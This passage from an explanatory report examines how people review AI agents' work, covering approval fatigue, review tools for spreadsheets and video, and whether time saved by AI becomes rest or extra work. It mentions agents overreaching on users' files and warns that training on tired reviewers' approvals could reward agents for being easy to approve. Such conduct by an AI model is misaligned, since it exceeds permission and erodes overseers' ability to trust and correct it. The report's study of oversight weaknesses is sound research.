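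Pauses are useful only while people attend to them. Most of the evidence on approval fatigue concerns permission prompts, which ask whether an agent may run a command or change a file. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 users of AI agents read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

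A high approval rate doesn't necessarily show an employer that the agent is doing well. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40% of the overreaching actions that the prompts showed them.

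That experiment also tested an alternative, having people write rules for the agent in advance. Among the first 94 participants, those rules stopped 25 percentage points less overreach than answering prompts did. People may find it easier to recognise a bad action than to foresee it, much as an editor can feel that a cut is wrong without having a rule against it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people can't approve every action when agents take long chains of them. It recommends asking for a decision only at defined points, based on an action's risk and whether it can be reversed, and reviewing some of the work in batches. By that standard, an agent building a valuation workbook would rarely need to stop, since the analyst can undo almost everything until she sends the file. The agent might still pause for her to approve the growth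 rate, because the whole valuation depends on it.

### Showing the formula behind a change

Approval prompts would be easier to judge if they showed more useful information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A reviewer may not know what the command will do even after reading it.

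PISTA proposes a "semantic diff" for spreadsheets. It shows the operation that caused the differences between two versions of a file, usually a formula, along with the cells it reads and fills. If one lookup formula changes 500 cells, the reviewer sees that formula with an explanation, whereas an ordinary diff would highlight all 500 cells.

This would help with the weekday error in the daily forecast described earlier. A row of 3,653 highlighted cells shows a plausible $100 on every weekday. The formula shows that the agent charges $100 on weekdays and nothing at weekends. An analyst who remembers that the cost averages $100 a day, weekends included, can then see that the weekend costs are missing, though she has to make that connection herself.

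The method works less well when an agent puts its logic in one long formula. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* describes another tool, ColDeco, that splits such a formula into intermediate columns. Omissions are harder to show, though a display of the cells a formula reads can reveal, for example, that it stops ten rows short. The evidence is also limited. PISTA's users said seeing the formulas made checking manageable, but only six of the 16 used that feature, and the researchers didn't test its effect separately from that of the pauses.

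### Choosing among several cuts

A video agent can make ten cuts of the same footage, and the editor then has to choose between them. In *VideoDiff*, Huh, Li and colleagues (2025) first asked eight professional editors to compare three cuts of one video. All eight found it very time-consuming. It was also mentally demanding, because they had to judge the story, pictures, captions and music together. Four watched the same cut several times, and one explained that he looks only at the colours while checking them. Reading the transcript couldn't replace watching, because a transcript doesn't show jump cuts or sentences that end too early.

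The researchers then built a tool that lines up ten AI-made cuts by section, on timelines with thumbnails or in transcripts. Twelve editors, half of them beginners, used it to answer questions such as which cuts show a pair of scissors. They also answered such questions with a standard interface that offered ten cuts without lining them up.

| | Standard interface | VideoDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | 74 seconds | 38 seconds |
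| Average accuracy | 66% | 93% |
| Mental demand, from 1 to 7 | 4.33 | 2.75 |
| Effort, from 1 to 7 | 4.42 | 2.92 |

This is the strongest result for any of the designs, because people worked faster and more accurately and found the work easier. But they answered questions about what the cuts contained, not which was best. Editors using the standard interface also had ten cuts, so the study doesn't show that choosing among ten is easier than reviewing one. Watching ten one-minute cuts takes ten minutes, nearly as long as watching the raw footage for a typical job in Timeline-Bench, which was about 12 minutes.

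VideoDiff could help editors check for omissions, which are the hardest thing to check in a video. It can lay each cut against the original footage and show thumbnails and keywords for the parts the AI left out. An editor who suspects the agent passed over a better take could look there first, without watching everything. But the thumbnails are only samples, and five participants missed an object that appeared too briefly to be in them.

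Some editors disliked their role when working with alternatives. One said of the standard interface, "I was just selecting like a judge", and another felt that using VideoDiff was like supervising AI. A third liked VideoDiff because it took over the tedious choices and left more time for the meaningful ones.

Another way to use alternatives is to have two agents build the same workbook and look where their answers disagree. That would expose many slips with little effort. But agreement would be weak evidence that the answers are right, since seven agents made the same mistake about share capital in the daily forecast.

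### Undoing an agent's edits

Once the editor has chosen a cut, she still has to repair it, which is hard if the agent returns only a rendered video. In *Cassette-Editor* (Zeng and Zhong, 2026), the agent and the editor work on the same timeline. The agent's changes go through the same software as manual ones and enter the same history, so the editor can inspect the agent's cuts, trim them by hand or undo them. She can't make changes while the agent is working, which prevents them from overwriting each other's work.

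The software also takes over some of the checking. When the agent deletes a clip, the software moves the later clips up and removes any attached title. It then tests the result against 110 rules, for example whether a dissolve has enough spare footage, and reports what the agent needs to fix. With the full system, the agent met the request in 92 of 93 trials, compared with 48 of 93 with basic tools. In another test, some clips ended up over the wrong words when the automatic adjustments were turned off. Without the software's help, an editor would have to find such faults by watching the video.

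No editors took part in the tests, and Zeng and Zhong state that the benefits to editors remain unmeasured. The tests scored whether the agent did what the request said, not how good the cut looked. In Timeline-Bench, most of the editors' complaints were about pacing, story and the choice of shots, which no rule of this kind can check. A shared timeline should make repairs easier and save some mechanical checking, but the editor still has to judge the cut.

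### What developers and employers could do

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools can't make up for a badly organised job, and they recommend changes for both developers and employers. They don't estimate how much effort each would take, so the last column below is a rough judgment.

| Area | Examples of their recommendations | Likely effect on the reviewer's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | She records her own view before seeing the agent's, or states what an approval rests on | More |
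| Choice of decisions | The agent works within set limits and hands over related changes in one batch, after software has checked what needs no judgment | Less |
| Monitoring of reviewers | The employer plants known errors, and watches for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant | About the same |
| Training | She regularly does the job without AI and learns which errors to expect | More |
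| Scheduling | She takes enforced breaks, and colleagues share long reviews | Less for each person |
| Roles | The reviewer has the right expertise, doesn't gain from approving the work, and has no volume targets | Depends on the job |

Some of these recommendations add effort on purpose. For example, asking for the reviewer's own answer first is the cognitive forcing described earlier. An analyst could take a minute or two to write down her own estimate of a growth rate before opening the workbook, but forming her own view of all 130 answers in the daily forecast would mean doing the job herself.

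Planted errors could help by giving the employer a direct measure of how many faults a reviewer catches and by making faults more frequent. Greater frequency, combined with feedback, was the one remedy that worked in the image-search experiments. But a useful measure requires many planted errors. If an analyst finds six out of ten, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to rate performance.

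They agree that better tools are part of the solution, but argue that tools and clearer explanations won't solve the problem on their own, because reading an explanation takes the same attention that fatigue wears down, and people can trust a wrong explanation. Tool trials support both sides, since VideoDiff made people more accurate and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display didn't.

Weak review could also affect the agents, because developers often train AI systems on what users approve. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and agents could become easier to approve without becoming more accurate. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers to check approval data against independent measures of how well people are reviewing.

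## Over a working week, does the saved effort become rest or more work?

Most of the time that AI saves seems to go into other work. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they put the saved time into other job tasks, fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure, and payroll records show that their hours hardly changed. In a South Korean survey, by contrast, workers apparently kept part of the saved time as rest on the job. Nearly all of this evidence concerns chatbots and coding tools, so it is a better guide to where saved time goes than to how tired analysts and editors who use agents are at the end of the week.

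### How lighter jobs can make a heavier day

The analyst from the earlier example needs four hours to finish a workbook by hand, at 40 units of effort an hour, or an hour and a half with an agent, at 70 units an hour. By hand, she finishes two in an eight-hour day. Whether the agent raises or lowers her total effort for the day depends on when she stops working.

| Her day (illustrative) | Workbooks | Hours | Total load |
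|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 2 | 8 | 320 |
| With the agent, same output | 2 | 3 | 210 |
| With the agent, half as many again | 3 | 4.5 | 315 |
| With the agent, until the day is full | 5⅓ | 8 | 560 |

If she handles up to three workbooks, she is no worse off than when she worked by hand. If she fills the day with briefing and review, her load rises by 75%, even though she still works eight hours.

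Employers can turn saved effort into more work by raising quotas, but workers also do this themselves. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months observing a 200-person American technology company and interviewed more than 40 of its employees. In an interview with the university's Laura Counts, Ye described employees doing more work, often without being asked. They took on tasks that used to belong to someone else or that nobody would have attempted, and kept several jobs going at once, sometimes with several agents running. They also sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, during what used to be breaks.

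Ye was most surprised that people talked about momentum while they were prompting and experimenting, but some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off when they looked back on their work more broadly. A workload questionnaire filled in after each task would probably record the momentum and miss the strain. Ye also thinks that extra output gradually becomes the standard, which pushes people to take on still more.

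The study covers one company, and Ye and her co-author Aruna Ranganathan describe it as work in progress. They had no similar company without AI for comparison, so some of the strain could have come from ordinary growth or a busy year. Their observations help explain how work can expand, but they are weaker evidence of how often that happens.

### What payroll records and time diaries show

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers to official monthly records of their pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations that chatbots are likely to affect, including accountants and financial advisors. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, through the end of 2024. They found no change in hours, even among people who used chatbots every day, and could rule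 out an average effect larger than 2%, or 48 minutes in a 40-hour week.

Unchanged hours could mean that workers rest more at their desks or that they fill the day with harder tasks. The survey answers favour the second explanation. Besides the 85% who moved saved time to other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the task that AI had shortened. Among users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 12% said the tools had added to their workload. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks in the survey involved checking quality or compliance. Among people who had never used a chatbot, 4% also reported extra work because of them, such as teachers checking whether homework was written by AI.

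Time diaries can record work that payroll records probably miss, such as a salaried analyst reading an agent's output at home. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used an American survey in which people account for the previous day in 15-minute blocks. They ranked occupations by how closely their tasks resemble the content of AI patents, then compared jobs a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ranking. After ChatGPT's release, people in the higher-ranked job worked 3.75 hours a week longer relative to those in the lower-ranked job. They mostly gave up time away from screens, such as relaxing, socialising and travelling.

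That would be a large effect if AI caused it, but the diaries end in 2023 and don't record whether anyone used AI. Humlum and Vestergaard reproduced a fall in early-career jobs in exposed Danish occupations, then found that the firms adopting chatbots hadn't caused it. The American hours could also have changed for reasons other than AI adoption. The Danish records are better evidence of what using a chatbot does, but the diaries still give a reason to worry about hours that employers don't record.

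The evidence of relief comes from a South Korean survey of 5,512 workers, which Suh and Oh (2026) conducted for the Bank of Korea and reported in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. Those who had used AI for work in the past week said it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, though roughly half reported almost no change. Time saved had almost no correlation with output (0.008), but people who saved more time were more satisfied with their jobs, even when their output stayed the same.

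Suh and Oh found that the share of working time users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, which is about half an hour a week, or a third of the time saved. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job. Workers may have spent some of the remaining time on other tasks, and some of the gap may come from the difficulty of estimating either number. Half an hour of rest still reduces the burden on workers, and productivity statistics would not show it.

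American workers report larger savings. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 31% of recent users said they would have needed one to two more hours that week without AI, and 30% said three hours or more. These answers rely on people imagining the work without AI, a comparison that participants got wrong in the experiments by Yu and colleagues described earlier.

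### When the extra work lands on the reviewers

The most detailed activity records come from software development, where agents are most advanced. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to complete twice as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The company reached the target ten months later.

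| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Days a month on which a developer was active | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Activity outside normal hours | 7% | 11% |

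Pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so a reviewer who still read every line would have had roughly three and a half times as much to read.

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Some of those silent approvals may have been sensible, since an AI tool had often checked the code already. Others could come from the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is reassuring, though He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many kinds of defect.

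Firms that use agents for workbooks could easily see the same shift. Junior analysts who produce twice as many forecasts save effort on each one, but the managers who sign them off have twice as many to review, so they must either work harder or check each one less thoroughly. Programmers can use automated tests to help check their work, but a valuation has few equivalents beyond the balance check, which misses errors like the weekday one.

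Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain in output, so developers mostly produced more within the days they already worked. Output changed little when the target was announced, but rose as each developer began using AI and then used it more, which fits Ye's account of people expanding their own work.

### Running several agents at once

Some of the extra load comes from the waiting time. An agent can take an hour over a workbook, and the obvious thing to do with that hour is to start another agent. Whether this helps depends on how much attention each product needs:

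number of agents one person can keep busy = 1 + (agent's running time ÷ person's time per job)

In the earlier nine-hour example, the analyst spends about five hours on briefing, review and repair for each workbook. If the agent runs for an hour, she can keep 1 + 1/5, or 1.2, agents busy, so a second agent would mostly add to the workbooks waiting for review. A video editor who has agents clean up sound files can keep seven busy if each file takes an agent 30 minutes and five minutes of her time.

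The formula leaves out the effort of getting back into a job. Suppose the editor needs ten minutes to remember what each file was for and what she had asked the agent to do. Her time per file rises from five minutes to 15, and the number of agents she can supervise drops from seven to three. Ten minutes hardly matters on the workbook. Switching therefore matters most for the short, easy jobs that look best suited to running in parallel.

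Reports from heavy users are consistent with this. Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, reports that Francesco Bonacci, founder of the software company Cua AI, described ending up with many half-finished projects. Each new capability tempted him to start something else, and his attention became more fragmented.

### The "brain fry" survey

In January 2026, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, ran the best-known survey of this kind of fatigue, questioning 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies. *Harvard Business Review* published the results in March. Search Engine Journal reports that 41% of the respondents were leaders, so the sample leans towards people who oversee work.

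Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Oversight meant tasks such as reading and interpreting model-written text, as opposed to leaving an agent to finish administrative chores. Respondents reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools and lower productivity with four or more.

The survey's term for this fatigue is "brain fry". Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of the respondents who used AI said they had at some point experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it "beyond one's cognitive capacity". That is at most 208 of the 1,488 people surveyed, and fewer if some didn't use AI. The rate was 26% in marketing and 19% in human resources, according to ITPro. Among people who had experienced brain fry, 34% intended to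 leave their company, compared with 25% of the others.

One finance director described going back and forth with AI to synthesise data and organise a piece of work until they could no longer tell whether it made sense and had to leave it until the next day. An analyst reviewing an agent's valuation late in the day might have a similar experience.

The results for repetitive work were more encouraging. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* reports that AI can help workers avoid emotional exhaustion when it replaces repetitive tasks and leaves time for creative ones. Brain fry is a fairly immediate mental fatigue, while burnout is exhaustion from chronic stress at work, so a person could have less of one and more of the other. For example, an agent could reduce a worker's burnout by taking over her data entry, but increase her brain fry by leaving her several reports to check each afternoon.

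The survey has several weaknesses as evidence that AI causes fatigue. Respondents answered it only once, so it can't show whether the AI use or the fatigue came first. A demanding job could also explain why someone is tired, oversees a lot of AI output and uses five tools. To answer yes to the question about brain fry, respondents had to accept that AI had caused their fatigue and that their use was excessive. Because the question was whether this had ever happened, one bad afternoon counts as much as a bad month.

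Most importantly for the analyst, the 14% is a difference between people who oversee AI closely and people who oversee it less, with no comparison to people who work without AI. Someone in the high-oversight group could still be using less effort than she would by hand. BCG also advises companies on how to introduce AI, so it has an interest in its researchers' conclusion that companies should redesign jobs and train managers, though they may still be right. The finding that oversight is tiring is believable mainly because it agrees with older research on monitoring, which had better measurements.

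### Sorting out colleagues' unchecked output

Saved effort can also turn into someone else's work. In September 2025 the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers about *workslop*, AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% had received some in the past month. Fortune (2025) reports that just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents had received it from people they managed and 16% from people above them.

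Respondents spent an average of an hour and 51 minutes on each piece, which the researchers convert into a cost of $186 a month per affected employee and over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. But BetterUp also states that dealing with a piece took only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves. The $186 appears to count the whole hour and 51 minutes. Counting only the extra 20 minutes would reduce the cost to about $34 a month, or $1.6 million a year for the company.

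Even by the smaller figure, the recipient loses time on each piece, but the survey gives little evidence on whether the two people together lose time overall. If the sender saved an hour by not doing the work properly and the recipient lost 20 minutes, the company gained 40 minutes, but the recipient still ended the day more tired. A workbook is harder for the recipient to check than for the sender, because she hasn't seen the brief and may not know which assumptions came from the client and which from the agent.

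The survey's figures are estimates from memory, and respondents had to judge whether a colleague had used AI. People may be quicker to suspect AI when a document is bad. The survey shows that many workers feel they are cleaning up after others, but not how much of this cleanup they were already doing when the same colleagues wrote poor reports by hand.

### Accountants and finance teams

Accountants provide the closest workplace evidence for spreadsheet work. Choi and Xie asked 277 accountants what they did and how they used AI over three consecutive working weeks, and analysed records from 79 small and midsize firms that used AI-based accounting software. Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs* reports that AI users moved about 8.5% of their time, or 3.5 hours a week, from data entry to work such as client communication and quality assurance. They also billed 21% more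 hours and closed the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner.

The users handled 55% more client support in a week, but CFO Brew (2025) notes that the number of different clients didn't differ significantly. They may have had more contact with the same clients. Either way, the saved time went into work. In the analyst's example, data entry takes 40 units an hour and quality assurance takes 70, so moving 3.5 hours from data entry to quality assurance adds 105 units to a 1,600-unit week, or about 7%, with no change in hours. Many accountants would surely prefer that week because it has less data entry and more interesting work, but its load would still be higher.

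The comparison between users and non-users isn't an experiment, so busier or more ambitious accountants may have taken up AI first. The tools were assistants that sorted transactions and drafted text, not agents that could build a ten-year forecast. Stanford GSB reports that 62% of respondents in the same survey were concerned about errors AI might make.

More recent figures on checking come mostly from companies that sell software. Bramwell (2026), in *Fact-Checking AI is Taking Up More of CFOs' and Finance Teams' Time*, reports on a survey by Datarails, which sells planning software to finance departments. Most of the finance chiefs surveyed don't trust AI to produce board-ready material. Their distrust is reasonable given the agents' pass rates, but a rise in checking time is weak evidence of a heavier burden. Checking time grows whenever a team gives AI more work, even if the team saves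 three hours for each hour spent checking. Datarails also benefits if finance teams believe that general AI tools need a lot of supervision.

Read literally, the headline of Cawley (2026), *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work*, means that correction takes up more than half of the working week. In METR's first trial, developers spent only about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, even though they rejected most of its suggestions.

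Activity records from a vendor are better evidence than opinions, but they need the same care. ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software, compared 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. ActivTrak (2026) reports that time rose in every category of work it measured, by 104% for email and 145% for chat. Yet across all the workers it monitors, the average workday got 2% shorter, while weekend work rose by more than 40%, as TechIntelPro notes. People can't double their time on everything in a shorter day, so either the increases started from small amounts, or they reflect new staff and new roles, or the AI users differ greatly from everyone else. A more plausible figure is the 23-minute daily drop in AI users' focused time, which one would expect if they were switching between more jobs.

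### Is routine work a rest?

If formatting and copying give an analyst a rest between hard decisions, she may lose more than she gains by handing those tasks to an agent.

Suppose her four-hour workbook takes three hours of formatting and copying, at 30 units of mental load an hour, and one hour of judgment at 70, for a total of 160. With the agent, she spends an hour and a half on briefing, review and repair at 70, for a total of 105. Losing the easy hours would cancel this saving only if it raised the load of the remaining work by about half, to 107 units an hour. That is hard to believe for one workbook, since she could take a walk afterwards. It is more believable over a whole day of reviews, but such a day would already be far heavier than before, even if routine work does nothing to restore her.

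The evidence is indirect and mixed. The BCG respondents who used AI for repetitive tasks were less burned out, and the Korean workers who saved time were more satisfied. But Ye saw workers at the technology company lose their pauses at lunch, before meetings and in the evening. Those were real breaks, whereas formatting a table still uses attention and is a poor substitute for stopping.

Losing routine work is probably less of a danger than having hard work take its place. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving groups of analysts the same number of workbooks to review in a day and filling the gaps between them with formatting, breaks or more reviewing. They could then measure each group's fatigue in the evening and how many planted errors it caught in the last workbook. If the formatting group did as well as the group that took breaks, that would suggest routine work is restful.

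Ye recommends short pauses before big decisions, protected time for concentration, and grouping AI output that isn't urgent so that people don't react to each piece as it arrives. Rogelberg reports that brain fry was less common where managers gave training and support. None of these studies tested such measures in a trial.

### Who decides where the time goes

Many companies have not decided whether the time AI saves should go to rest or more work. In a survey of 11,749 people by BCG (2026), 42% of frontline employees who use AI regularly said they saved a full day or more each week, but 66% had little or no guidance on what to do with it. A day is 20% of a working week, ten times the largest change in hours consistent with the Danish records. Either people overestimate the saving, or they use nearly all of it during working hours, so their recorded hours barely change.

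When nobody decides how the saved time will be used, the worker's position probably determines whether it becomes rest or more work. Jiang and colleagues found that the working day lengthened most where a few employers dominated local hiring and workers had little bargaining power. It also lengthened more in highly competitive industries, where customers tend to get the benefit through lower prices or better service. The Korean workers, by contrast, seem to have kept some of the time because their output targets didn't change. An analyst whose manager expects one forecast a week can go home earlier, but one who is judged on the number of forecasts probably can't. A salaried analyst whose firm bills clients by the hour has to fill the saved hours with other billable work.

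None of these surveys measured whether video editors' saved effort becomes rest or more work. The closest groups are marketing staff, who often commission and approve videos and had the highest rate of brain fry, and 43 culture, arts and sports professionals in the Korean survey, for whom a single task accounted for 84% of the time saved. We can infer little about an editor's deadlines or pay from either group.

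A freelance editor's contract could matter more to her than the tool. In the earlier example, an agent cut the time for a sixty-second commercial from 14 hours to 5.4 on average. At $70 an hour, she used to earn $980 for the commercial. If she charges that as a fixed fee, she earns the same and has 8.6 hours free. If she bills by the hour, she earns $378 and the client saves $602. To earn $980 again, she has to edit 2.6 commercials and work 14 hours, nearly all of them spent briefing, reviewing and repairing. Fixed fees protect her only until competitors with the same agents start to charge less.
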